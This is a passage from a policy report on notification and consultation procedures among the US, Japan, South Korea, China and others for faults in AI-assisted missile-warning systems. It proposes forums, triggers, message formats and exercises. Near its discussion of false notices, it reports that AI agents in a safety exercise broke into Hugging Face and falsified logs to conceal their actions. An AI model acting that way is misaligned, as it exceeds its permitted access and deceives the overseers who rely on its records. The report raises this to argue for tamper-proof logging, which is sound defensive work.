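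But most members of the ASEAN forums have no stake in a Korean missile track, and decisions require consensus. North Korea also might not attend. In 2025 it missed the Regional Forum's annual meeting for the first time since joining in 2000, apparently because it had broken off relations with the host, Malaysia, in 2021. The forums would probably be most useful as cover for a small side meeting among the six governments.

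Unofficial dialogues offer more freedom. Officials attend the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, which began in 1993, in a private capacity alongside scholars, though North Koreans have come only occasionally. The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, which published Ariga's paper on fragmented governance, has member committees in both China and North Korea, and Taiwanese scholars can join some of its work as individuals. Participants can argue about what counts as interference without committing their governments, but they have no authority to order a duty officer to send a warning.

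Wolfsthal and colleagues have the most detailed regional plan. They would put a risk-reduction centre in every capital, or at least connect pairs of capitals, using a system like the one between Washington and Moscow. Messages appear on the recipient's screen without anyone having to pick up a telephone. This is a great advantage in Northeast Asia, where China and North Korea have both left hotlines unanswered. The sender would at least know that the message had arrived, and could learn something from a lack of reply.

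The United States and Russia could show their equipment to the others or offer to extend their network. Before any government committed itself, national science academies could run a test version for several months while military officers observed. This seems a sensible way to begin, because running a test would not mean recognizing any country's nuclear status. Wolfsthal and colleagues say such a system would cost little or nothing. That is probably too optimistic about staffing, because someone in each capital would need authority to act on a message at any hour. In Beijing, arranging this may be harder than setting up the computers.

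They also propose an open-source "fusion cell", where experts from all the countries would study commercial satellite images and other public data together. Universities could run a trial, since the governments are unlikely to agree on a permanent centre soon. The cell could help in the days after an alarm, when governments were arguing about what had happened. It would seldom help in the first minutes, because commercial satellites do not watch every launch site continuously. Wolfsthal and colleagues warn that AI-made forgeries are making public evidence less reliable, which is another reason for rivals to examine the same images together.

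These proposals come from two years of work and workshops in Seoul and Tokyo, mainly among American, Japanese and South Korean experts, with advice from specialists on China and Russia. The proposals may be sound, but this process gives little indication of whether Beijing or Pyongyang would accept them.

Mongolia could host the meetings. ISDP points out that the country lies between China and Russia, has stayed neutral and maintains good relations with countries in Europe, North America and the Indo-Pacific. It also has relations with both Koreas. Its annual Ulaanbaatar Dialogue already brings people from across the region together outside the alliances, and ISDP wants future sessions to cover AI and cyber norms. Mongolia has hosted delicate meetings before, including one in March 2014 at which the parents of Megumi Yokota, a Japanese girl whom North Korean agents had abducted in 1977, met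 their granddaughter for the first time.

Neutral venues seem especially important for military AI. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations on the subject that the UN's disarmament research institute helped run in 2025. Participants who discussed AI in nuclear command wanted "neutral and depoliticized spaces" where all sides could talk. Some added that such spaces would be of little use without the political will to take part.

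A regional body would most likely fail in this way: delegations would meet, disagree on a joint statement, and spend the next year negotiating its wording. If there were no tested contact list after two years, the officials who handle warning data should stop waiting for the body.

### The global forums

Global forums have the most members and the most legitimacy. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin found in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that global efforts on AI and security became broader and deeper during 2025. Supporters of global forums argue that a rule against letting machines control nuclear weapons should bind every state, and that states without advanced armies should have a say in it.

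The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a commitment to 20 principles, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. More have signed since. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 countries, including Japan and South Korea but not the United States, China or Russia.

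RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, noted that more than 50 countries had endorsed the first summit's text and more than 60 had endorsed the second's. The 2026 text was the first that neither the United States nor China supported. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits on military AI but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027, which will focus more on putting principles into practice, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026).

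The majorities at the United Nations are larger, but the same powers are missing from them. The vote counts are in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| UN resolution, December 2025 | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents with forces in Northeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI and international peace | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia, North Korea |
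| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, North Korea |

The nuclear resolution calls for human control and oversight of the whole command and communications system. That is broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China did not vote against either resolution, so its diplomats might accept the UN wording more readily than American diplomats would in talks between the two countries.

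The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a later, similar one because it feared a first step towards global governance of the technology, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The later resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026, which the United States did not attend (Arms Control Association, 2026). The talks' mandate, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was only to share views and produce a factual summary. In October, American diplomats said the UN was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

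A treaty banning nuclear weapons has been in force since January 2021, and its first review conference took place at the end of 2026. There, 75 states urged the nuclear powers to keep their weapons fully under human control. ETV Bharat (2026) reported that every nuclear-armed state boycotted the conference.

Autonomous weapons have a separate process. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, gave experts two years to draw up an international instrument. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The Red Cross said 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier,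 according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and the convention decides by consensus. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames some states for using the consensus rule to block progress for more than a decade.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of the Korean incident. Human Rights Watch defines these weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor data, and a program that combines radar tracks and advises an officer does not engage targets.

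No global forum has a duty officer, a secure line to the region's headquarters or authority to ask why a satellite has gone silent, but these forums can supply terms and checklists that could save regional officials months of argument. Participants in the 2025 consultations, for example, wanted talks on AI in nuclear command to include early warning, and they worked through a tabletop exercise that covered incident response. Getting the states that own the systems to accept the rules is harder, and the REAIM summits have become less successful at it since 2024.

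### Would wider partnerships or Pax Silica help?

Ariga also wants Japan and South Korea to learn from partners outside the region. Japan is developing a fighter aircraft with Britain and Italy, and Japan and South Korea both work with NATO on cyber defence and emerging technologies. Ariga thinks such contacts spread habits of responsible behaviour. ISDP would add India and Australia.

This is useful for training and for testing software, and it gives Tokyo and Seoul some alternative to American practice. It would help little during an alarm, because Britain and Italy have no warning radars near Korea and no special knowledge of North Korea's intentions. Including them in the warning procedure would mainly add people who need clearance. They could attend exercises instead.

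Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips, minerals and computing power for AI, is a more original option. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all have important roles in it. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) argues that these roles give the three countries leverage, because the United States cannot build military AI without them. The three could require suppliers to meet common standards for testing, documentation and incident reporting before taking part in joint projects. Ariga also proposes joint training, common rules for tracking where data came from, and talks among companies about shared terms and safeguards.

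Requiring suppliers to report incidents is the best part of the plan, because it would turn the disclosure clause that military contracts need into a common standard. Rules on the origin of data would also help an officer tell whether two alerts came from the same source.

But the leverage is weaker than Ariga suggests. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for putting new models into military use within 30 days of their public release, and says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials who believe this will not welcome a foreign testing requirement. As Ariga acknowledges, allies also depend on the United States. Those that buy American systems rely on American updates, and European operators of the F-35 fighter already worry that Washington could ground their aircraft by withholding updates.

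Ariga's own example is ambiguous. In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to remove certain safeguards for the Pentagon. The government banned its products, but US forces kept using Claude in operations against Iran. Ariga takes this as evidence that the Pentagon depends on its suppliers, but it also shows that a supplier can object and still have its product used in war.

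Pax Silica exists partly to keep advanced technology from China, so Beijing will not treat it as neutral. Pax Silica could reasonably set rules for what the allies buy, but a channel for talking to China should have no connection with it.

### Taiwan and North Korea

Taiwan and North Korea are the hardest governments to include, and a false alarm involving either could be among the most dangerous.

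Taiwan has already had a minor warning error. On 9 January 2024, days before a presidential election, its defence ministry sent an alert to phones across the island about a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite, and the English version called the rocket a missile. Taiwan also has a powerful American-made warning radar that could help confirm or rule out a launch from China.

Formal membership for Taiwan would nevertheless do more harm than good. China would refuse to join any body that treated Taiwan as a government, and might leave talks it had already joined. Wolfsthal and colleagues expect a harsh political and military reaction if Taiwan entered even an allied missile-defence network. The Quincy Institute wants all three allies to keep their contacts with Taipei strictly unofficial, partly to avoid encouraging a move towards independence.

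Unofficial contacts can still carry a fault notice. The American Institute in Taiwan, which does the work of an embassy, could pass on a warning that a shared data source had become unreliable, and Taipei could report a problem with its own radar the same way. Computer specialists have another route through APCERT, an Asia-Pacific network that runs joint drills and includes both China's and Taiwan's national cyber response teams. Taiwanese scholars can help draft terms in unofficial dialogues. Taiwan was also a guest at Pax Silica's first meeting in December 2025, so its chip companies could adopt the same reporting standards.

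None of this connects Taipei to Beijing during an alarm. Washington would have to speak to each separately, which is slow and depends on both trusting an American account of events. A direct China–Taiwan line would be better, but neither government can open one alone.

North Korea is a different problem because it would probably stay away even if the other governments invited it. It demands acceptance as a nuclear-armed state, and Washington, Tokyo and Seoul do not want to grant that by including it in talks. But it does join other governments when the terms suit it. In November 2026 it co-sponsored a Russian resolution on AI that a UN committee passed by 79 votes to 57. The resolution explicitly excludes military uses, according to CNews.

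The allies can also reach Pyongyang without its cooperation. When North Korea stopped answering the Panmunjom line in 2013, UN Command officers read messages across the border through a megaphone. Sweden's embassy in Pyongyang can deliver American notes, though not within minutes. Russia and China have treaties with North Korea and could forward a message, if Washington accepted that they would read it first.

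The most promising precedent comes from shipping. Before satellite launches in 2023 and 2024, North Korea notified Japan's coast guard, which issues navigation warnings for that part of the Pacific. The two countries have no military channel, but North Korea could use this civilian safety system because it required neither diplomatic recognition nor a reply. If countries in the region announced missile tests through the same system, North Korea could take part without joining an agreement or organization.

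The allies should not tell North Korea everything they tell each other. If a warning satellite fails, Seoul needs to know, but Pyongyang should not find out, since it could exploit the gap. Pyongyang does need to hear that a rise in American readiness is precautionary and that no attack is coming. The same caution applies to China.

### Which members for which task

No single group suits every task, so the arrangement should be a set of small groups with an agreed way to pass messages between them. The three allies could go first, because they can exchange fault notices without adding a member or getting China's consent. The US–China channel is the next priority.

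The United States belongs to both groups, so the design depends heavily on American duty officers and on Washington's willingness to pass information on. Japan and South Korea should therefore keep their own lines to the Chinese military and try to extend them to cover warning systems, even if calls often go unanswered.

| Task | Who should take part | Why | How others find out |
|---|---|---|---|
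| Warn that a sensor, data link or AI system is unreliable | The three allies | They share the data and can act within minutes | Washington tells Taipei if Taiwan relies on the same source |
| Ask whether a rival caused interference | The United States and China, or the United States and Russia | The suspected government may be the only one that knows | Washington tells Tokyo and Seoul |
| Ask whether North Korea launched a missile, or explain a raised alert | The UN Command and the North Korean army | They have the only standing line | The UN Command tells Seoul, and Washington tells Tokyo |
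| Give notice of missile tests | Pairs of rivals first, then the whole region | The messages are routine and reveal little | Public navigation warnings |
| Agree on terms and message formats | Unofficial regional dialogues, perhaps in Mongolia | Nobody has to recognise anyone or share secrets | Published drafts |
| Examine public evidence after an incident | A regional group of university experts | Rivals can check the same images | Published findings |
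| Make suppliers report faults | The allies, with Pax Silica partners | Buyers can put the duty in contracts | Governments pass on faults that affect shared systems |
| Set rules on human control and autonomous weapons | Global forums | The rules should apply to every armed force | Public texts and votes |

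## Write the notification and consultation procedure

Small groups with different members need a way to pass warnings to each other. Governments could connect their channels loosely, by adding an item to the agenda of existing meetings, or tightly, by putting officers from every country in one building.

### How closely to join the channels

| Degree of integration | What changes | Law | Staff | Clearances | Money |
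|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared agenda item | Each channel's regular meeting also discusses faults that start in other domains | None | A visiting specialist at each meeting | Existing ones, if the talks stay general | Travel |
| Duty to copy alerts | An office that finds a fault must tell every channel it could affect | An order in each country and an exchange of letters among the allies | Named contacts on existing shifts | Advance permission to release standard messages | Message formats, training, small software changes |
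| Joint incident desk | Officers from the three allies sit together at all hours | A memorandum on hosting, powers and secrecy | About 15 officers | Access to several domains for each officer | Salaries and secure computers |
| Single regional centre | Six governments staff one building | A formal agreement on legal status, liability and funding | About 30 officers, plus interpreters and technicians | No common clearance is realistic | A building, a network and a shared budget |

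The staff numbers are estimates. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled at all times takes about five people, allowing for leave and training.

The duty to copy alerts is a better starting point for the three allies than an agenda item, which is easy to add but can't help an officer on night shift. In the Korean incident, that duty would have required the American satellite operators to tell missile-warning officers in Seoul and Tokyo that the data had become unreliable.

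But the operators might not know who depends on their data. Each government should therefore keep a list of the warning systems that use each satellite, radar, data link and piece of software. When something fails, its operator could look it up and notify every office listed beside it, without having to judge whether the fault mattered. The complete list would be useful to a spy, so operators should hold only the entries for their own systems.

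The allies can probably share fault notices under their existing secrecy agreements. The 2014 arrangement may be too narrow to cover an unexplained satellite fault, but GSOMIA and Washington's separate agreements with Japan and South Korea could cover it. An exchange of letters could confirm that those three agreements apply to fault notices.

A joint desk would make sense if the notices often needed explaining. Hawaii is the obvious place, because the launch-warning link already runs through it. A regional centre should come last, if at all. It would raise the same disputes over money, tax and liability that stalled the American–Russian centre in Moscow, and it could use only information that all six governments were willing to share.

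Washington can order the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue with China, to pass any Chinese message about satellites or warning systems to the Pentagon immediately. This does not require Beijing's consent, though Beijing could give its own officials a similar order.

### What the published proposals offer

Ariga proposes a shared agenda covering the integrity of data in warning systems, ambiguous interference in cyberspace or space, and the shrinking time for decisions. Officials would compare how each government interprets an uncertain event and what it does next, without having to standardise their equipment or disclose sensitive details. They might discover, for example, that one headquarters treats an unexplained satellite outage as hostile after ten minutes and another only after a day.

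Ariga also wants agreed practices for consultation when a cyber or space incident disrupts strategic systems. This is the right kind of routine, but the proposal does not specify what would start a consultation, who would call whom, or how quickly.

Su and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), start with nuclear forces and suggest two tiers of rules. The upper tier would extend a general commitment to human control over nuclear decisions to every nuclear-armed state. In the lower tier, those states would identify the nuclear systems where advanced AI worries them most and agree on technical limits for each. They would also coordinate national rules for missile defences, space surveillance and other systems that affect nuclear weapons. The tiers are separate because AI changes quickly, and a limit that suits one system may not suit another.

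In 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This wording is useful for the upper tier because "informing" could cover warning software, which the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi does not cover. The United States left the wording out of its own 2023 declaration on military AI after allies indicated that the subject needed much more discussion. The 2024 REAIM text restored it, but without China's support.

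For the longer term, Su and colleagues list hotlines, joint data centres, risk-reduction centres for AI incidents, and talks between armed forces about doctrine and rules of engagement. They also suggest a norm against "poisoning", or deliberately corrupting, the safety-critical data that AI systems learn from or receive. That norm would suit Northeast Asia well because missile-warning feeds are among the most safety-critical data.

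They acknowledge that AI does not necessarily change a weapon's physical appearance, so inspectors could hardly tell whether it was there, let alone how far it had influenced a decision. Nuclear secrecy makes such inspection practically impossible, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits what nuclear-armed states can work on with others. A notice to Tokyo or Seoul should therefore describe the doubtful data and leave out how American nuclear forces use them.

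The most detailed model of how an AI-powered military crisis unfolds comes from a US–China dialogue run by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides such a crisis into four phases. In the initiation phase, a system fails or a government uses it dangerously. In the action phase, the system does something, which causes harm in the effect phase. The harmed state then reacts in the response phase. If that reaction also relies on AI, it creates another chance of failure.

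Sisson lists seven ways a crisis can start. Three are technical: an error in the AI model that engineers can identify, one that they cannot, and a natural distortion of the signal. The other four are government actions: disrupting a system intentionally, disrupting one accidentally or without authorisation, and destroying one in either of those ways.

The list would be a good checklist for investigators, but it is less useful in the first minutes of an outage, when a software error, a solar storm and deliberate jamming may look alike to the operator. A broken satellite part also doesn't fit neatly under any of the seven items, although the resulting gap could mislead the AI just as badly.

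Sisson acknowledges that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely such crises are. Governments could instead set priorities by counting the scenarios they can foresee, or by starting with the systems closest to deployment. Missile warning would rank high under the second method because the launch-warning link is already in use.

Two members of the dialogue replied with practical suggestions. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, wants a shared list of failures, standard procedures for when AI-enabled equipment has unintended effects, and a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command systems. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants error logs that sort failures by type and impact, and regular reports on cases where a system's decisions differed sharply from what its operators expected.

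### What triggers a message

Experts have suggested several triggers for the planned US–China channel on AI incidents. Paul Triolo, Kyle Chan and Melanie Sisson gave theirs to VOA. Logogram offers a formal definition, and CISS suggests building the dialogue around three broad categories of risk. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) includes military accidents. The table tests each idea against the satellite outage in the Korean incident.

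| Proposed trigger | Suggested by | Would it cover the satellite outage? |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous AI agent gets into websites or other internet resources without permission | Triolo | Only after investigators had traced the outage to an agent |
| Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts a hospital | Chan | No, because nobody has yet suffered harm |
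| An accident in AI research, or a deliberate attack using AI | Sisson | Only once the cause was known |
| An AI fault or misuse that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Logogram | Probably not; it also excludes gradual loss of performance |
| Misuse by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced AI, or systemic risk | CISS | Perhaps, but the categories are too broad to guide a duty officer |
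| A military autonomous system behaves in a way its government did not intend | Ruhl | No, though it would cover a stray drone |

Most of these triggers were meant for civilian accidents, so it is understandable that they miss military ones. But nearly all of them depend on knowing that AI was involved or that somebody has been harmed, and a warning officer needs the message before either is clear.

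The loss of reliable data, whatever the cause, should therefore trigger allied notification. A suitable rule would require a notice when a source that feeds the shared warning picture has been missing or doubtful for ten minutes.

The ten-minute threshold is a compromise between reporting every fault and keeping the number of messages low enough that officers will read them. Suppose the allies share data from 30 sources and each has one fault a week. If every fault produced a message, officers would receive 1,560 a year and would soon stop reading them. If only one fault in ten lasted at least ten minutes, they would receive 156, or three a week. The software could show shorter faults as a grey mark beside the source's name on the screen, which nobody would have to read or answer.

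This threshold would miss a fault that began two minutes before a launch. The rule therefore needs an exception requiring operators to send the notice immediately if a possible missile appears while a source is down. In the Korean incident, the data had been patchy for 20 minutes, so Seoul and Tokyo would have received the notice about ten minutes before the radar alert.

Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could also overload leaders with information during a crisis. A notification scheme that forwarded every fault to them would make this worse.

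A government should notify a rival only if it suspects that the rival is interfering with its warning systems, perhaps by accident, or if it has taken a precaution that the rival can see and might misread. It should not report an outage alone, because the rival might exploit the outage. This narrower rule will miss some events that the rival would have liked to hear about, but messages that arrive only a few times a year are more likely to get attention.

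### Who may send it, and how soon

Among the allies, the officer on duty at the affected system should send the notice without asking for approval. That officer knows about the fault first, and a superior who had to approve it may be asleep or worried about embarrassment. Senior officials would keep control by approving the format and recipients in advance.

It is much less clear who should send a message to Beijing. The White House and the State Department led the American delegation at the 2024 AI talks, according to Geopolitechs, but the Treasury leads now. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in governing advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for risk-reduction diplomacy with China. It identifies a similar problem in Beijing.

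For civilian incidents, Logogram suggests pairing each foreign ministry with a technical body: the State Department with the US government's AI testing centre, and China's foreign ministry with the country's internet regulator. That would work if an AI model escaped. For military AI, Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels, which makes more sense for an incident involving a warning satellite. They would also use a standing US–China dialogue to agree on definitions and notification procedures.

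However, the existing telephone line between the two defence ministries is too slow. Logogram reports that a call requires 48 hours' notice. The crisis-communication memorandum that the two presidents promised in September could add a text link between duty officers that needs no appointment.

Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the American–Russian centres pass on information that governments produce themselves. With AI, companies may know more than the government, and some of the recent hacking incidents came to light only because the companies reported them. Triolo therefore wants both governments to require domestic reports of serious AI incidents before they set a threshold for notifying each other.

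NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a US government workshop, distinguishes information sharing, in which companies and governments continuously exchange safety lessons, from incident reporting, which is formal notice to a designated authority. A supplier of warning software should have to report a fault in a live system within minutes to the command that uses it, and the command would then notify the allies. The governments need not wait for a complete national system, which Logogram argues could take too long, because a few military contracts are easier to amend than a national law.

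The allied notice should go out within two minutes of the trigger, even if the cause is unknown. Updates should follow about every 20 minutes, with a closing message when the data are reliable again. A message to a rival about a visible precaution should be sent before the forces move if possible, and otherwise within half an hour. Some fast notices will turn out to be wrong, so officers need an equally fast way to withdraw them. The occasional error is worth accepting to avoid a delay like the 48 hours India took to acknowledge its stray missile.

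### What to include and what to leave out

A first notice to an ally can be very short. The receiver needs to know which source is affected, since when, how to treat its data, whether anyone knows the cause, and when to expect an update.

The notice should leave out the satellite's position, the area it can no longer watch, any technical evidence and any guess about who is to blame. Getting intelligence officials to approve a guess would take time, and the guess would be hard to retract. Logogram would also keep blame out of the AI incident channel. Nor does a fault notice need source code, classified data, sensitive workflows or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* argues Washington and Beijing can avoid sharing even when they cooperate on testing military AI.

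Secrecy would keep a Japanese commander from knowing which area the satellite had stopped watching, and so from sending a destroyer to cover it. The American operators could supply that detail later, through the existing bilateral channel, to the few people who would use it.

Three further entries deal with AI.

The sender should state whether automated processing shaped the alert and which parts are measurements. Fusion software may fill a gap in the data with an estimate that can look like a real track on the screen. A mark such as "E" for estimated would be enough, provided it stayed attached when someone forwarded or summarised the alert. Losing it would repeat the problem with the false report about the Chinese ship.

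The next entry records whether a human checked the alert, and against what. Sun warns that in many systems the human gives only formal approval and has little real chance to intervene, so the receiver would learn very little from a box marked "approved by an officer". The receiver could weigh a more specific claim, such as "An officer compared this track with the raw radar data at 06:21", and investigators could check it later. Such an entry would also fit the understanding on human involvement that Bessent described to CNBC, as Reuters reported.

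The remaining entry shows whether two sources share data. The allies could give every satellite, radar and ground station a code letter and list the relevant letters on each alert. If two alerts both depended on source K, an officer would count them as one and wouldn't need to know what K was. The codes should also cover software, because two separate radars can make the same mistake if they run the same faulty program.

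### A sample message

The messages below are illustrations and do not come from any government. In the scenario, the satellite data becomes unreliable at 06:00, a South Korean radar reports a possible missile at 06:20, and American forces later raise their readiness.

| Entry | Allied version, to Seoul and Tokyo | Rival version, to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 06:12 | 06:45 |
| Subject | Infrared warning data from source K are unreliable | We are investigating a disturbance to satellite services |
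| Time of problem | Since 06:00 | Between 05:30 and 06:30 |
| Request | Do not treat silence from K as evidence that there was no launch | Check whether any activity under your control could be interfering with satellites or their ground stations. If so, stop it |
| Military activity | None to report | Some of our forces are taking precautions. We are not preparing an attack |
| Automated processing | Fusion software may be filling gaps; estimated tracks carry the mark E | Software contributed to our assessment |
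| Human check | An operator compared K with the raw signal at 06:09 | Officers reviewed the data before ordering the precautions |
| Shared data | K and M use the same ground station; count them as one source | Left out |
| Cause | Unknown | Unknown. This is a question and not an accusation |
| Next message | 06:30 | 07:15 |
| Reply | Repeat the request and give your name | Confirm receipt now; answer when you can |

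The request is the most important line in the allied version, since it keeps an officer from dismissing the radar alert just because the satellite has not sent one.

The rival version gives a wide time window, so that Chinese officials can check their own activities without learning exactly when the data failed. It does not identify the satellite or reveal whether the problem continues. But if China was jamming the satellite on purpose, it would still learn that the United States had noticed and that the jamming might have worked. The procedure should therefore let American commanders delay the question until they have other coverage, and send only the lines about precautions in the meantime.

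North Korea should get only the entry on military activity, through the Panmunjom line.

### How the receiver confirms it and what happens next

A computer receipt shows that a message arrived, but not that anyone understood it, so the allied officer should read the request back, by voice or text, within two minutes. If nobody does, the sender should contact the next person on the list.

The procedure with China has to separate acknowledging a message from answering it. Logogram reports that calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered after the American bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and the Hainan collision in 2001. A Chinese duty officer may never have authority to explain what a military unit was doing, but could perhaps have standing permission to press a key marked "received". The Americans would then know that the line was working and that China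 had decided not to reply.

The receiver must also be able to confirm who sent the message. AI can imitate an official's voice, so Kahl wants both governments to agree on ways to verify text and voice, and to promise never to simulate each other's official messages. The simplest check is to call back on a number exchanged in person. Digitally signed text is faster, and a duty officer can prepare for a voice call while the computer checks the signature.

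Consultation should begin when a notice affects a decision someone is about to make. The allied call needs one person from each country who understands the system and one who can speak for the headquarters. Brookings recommends a similar pairing of senior officials and technical experts for the US–China talks, after the 2024 meeting in Geneva went badly without it. The call should cover the questions on Ariga's agenda: which data are still sound, whether anyone has evidence of interference, and which decisions can wait. The callers should also tell each other about any precautions they plan, so that no headquarters mistakes another's response for new evidence.

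Participants in the call need not agree on the cause of the problem. If Seoul suspects jamming and Washington suspects a software fault, they can still agree not to rely on source K for the next hour.

### When it goes to leaders

Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should be reported quickly to both countries' leaders. That is sensible, but American warning satellites serve nuclear forces every day, so applying the rule literally would mean telling the president every time a satellite's signal was patchy.

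A narrower test is whether the fault would change what a leader believes or decides. If nobody is briefing the president about a missile, a satellite outage can stay with the duty officers. Once a possible missile appears, the president should be told about the outage in the missile briefing itself, in a sentence such as "The satellite that would normally confirm this is not working." A separate briefing might arrive too late or go to a different adviser.

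Leaders should also hear when a rival has not acknowledged a question about interference and their own forces are about to take a step that the rival will see. They may be able to use a personal contact or postpone the step. Telling them too early could turn a small fault into a political matter that neither leader can drop without appearing weak. But waiting is riskier if a commander is preparing to strike, and leaders should then hear of the fault immediately.

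### False and manipulative notices

Anyone who can send these notices can also misuse them. An intruder might report that a working radar is faulty so that officers ignore a real missile. A government might describe a deliberate attack on a satellite as an accident. It might also send true notices selectively to learn how its rival responds.

Three rules would limit the damage from a forged notice. Only the operator of a source should be able to report it as faulty. The notice should add a warning to the screen and never remove the underlying data. An officer who receives a notice during a live alert should confirm it through a second channel.

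Lies by a rival government are harder to detect. Suppose Washington thinks a satellite failure is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and Beijing then reports an accident. If Beijing would send that message after 80% of real accidents and also after 80% of attacks, the chance of an attack is still 50%. If it would send the message after only 10% of attacks, the chance falls to about 11%. These numbers are invented, but in general a report of an accident is useful only if the government is less likely to send it after an attack than after a real accident.

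Details that the receiver can check make lying riskier. A vague statement that "a test went wrong" carries no risk for the sender. If the sender gives a start time, a frequency and a promise to stop transmitting at 07:00, the receiver can see whether the interference stops. Sun wants crisis channels to include such technical checks, to separate real failures from hostile acts. These checks would work better for jamming than for a fault inside an AI system, which leaves less for outsiders to observe.

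Error logs could help afterwards, but AI systems can tamper with them. VOA cites a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A military system should therefore send its logs to a separate computer that it cannot alter.

Other signs of manipulation would appear only over time. The sender might report accidents mainly before its own military operations, never send the promised update, or refuse to discuss the incident later. Godek and Elmgren's proposed dialogue includes a review after each incident. The reviewers could record which notices matched what the other side observed. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) adds that once rivals share expectations about behaviour,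 a departure from them can serve as an early warning.

A reassuring message can also be sincere. In 2020, according to Ruhl, American officials learned that the Chinese army seriously feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, allegedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if one were coming. Ruhl counts this among the cases where a hotline seems to have helped. The Chinese general could not verify the promise, but he could watch whether American forces acted consistently with it.

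The safest rule is for any receiver to treat a rival's notice as a reason to wait and check, but never as a reason to switch off a sensor or stand down a defence. This would still give an honest sender the delay it sought, while limiting a dishonest sender's gain to a few minutes.

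## Rehearse the procedure and keep it working when governments change

Officers on a night shift are unlikely to use a message format for the first time in an emergency. The United States, Japan and South Korea could practise using it in Freedom Edge, an exercise they already hold every year.

### Four rounds of Freedom Edge

The Freedom Edge exercise came out of the 2023 Camp David summit. In *Securing the future of US–Japan–South Korea cooperation*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Kanodia (2025) distinguishes it from exercises that are three-way only in name, in which US forces train with each ally separately at the same place and time.

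| Round | Domains | Notable features |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Mostly maritime | Aimed partly at better sharing of missile warnings |
| November 2024 | Sea, air and cyber | Three days, with the carrier USS George Washington; journalists saw some sessions |
| 15–19 September 2025 | Sea, air, cyber, missile defence and special operations | No US carrier; first tabletop exercise on cyber defence |
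| 7–11 September 2026 | Sea, air, cyber, missile defence and medical | No US carrier; more work on cyber defence and real-time data sharing |

In 2026 the forces trained in international waters near the South Korean island of Jeju, while staff worked at command posts in Japan. The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, Japan highlight firm 3-way security cooperation* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three countries would send six destroyers with Aegis air-defence systems, as well as patrol aircraft, fighters and refuelling tankers. Lieutenant General Stephen Jost, the commander of US forces in Japan, said this round put more emphasis on coordinating cyber defence and on medical training. US Pacific Command, the Hawaii headquarters formerly called Indo-Pacific Command, had also promised better real-time data sharing and harder air-defence scenarios.

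Nearly everything the three militaries have published about Freedom Edge concerns interoperability, the ability of their forces to operate together. At the 2026 opening, a Japanese admiral said the exercise should improve interoperability "including in cross-domain operations" (U.S. Pacific Command, *Freedom Edge 2026 Opening Ceremony Marks Start of Trilateral Exercise*, 2026). There is no public evidence that anyone in the exercise had to make a decision using bad data.

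The closest thing to such a rehearsal was the cyber tabletop exercise in 2025. Participants drafted "communication flow" charts showing how intelligence would travel among the three countries, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Freedom Edge 2025* (2025). A fault-notice procedure needs a chart like this that includes the missile-warning officers, but the three militaries have not published theirs. Policy officials have held their own tabletop exercises, some of which touched on the Taiwan Strait, but Kanodia found that none involved joint planning for a crisis.

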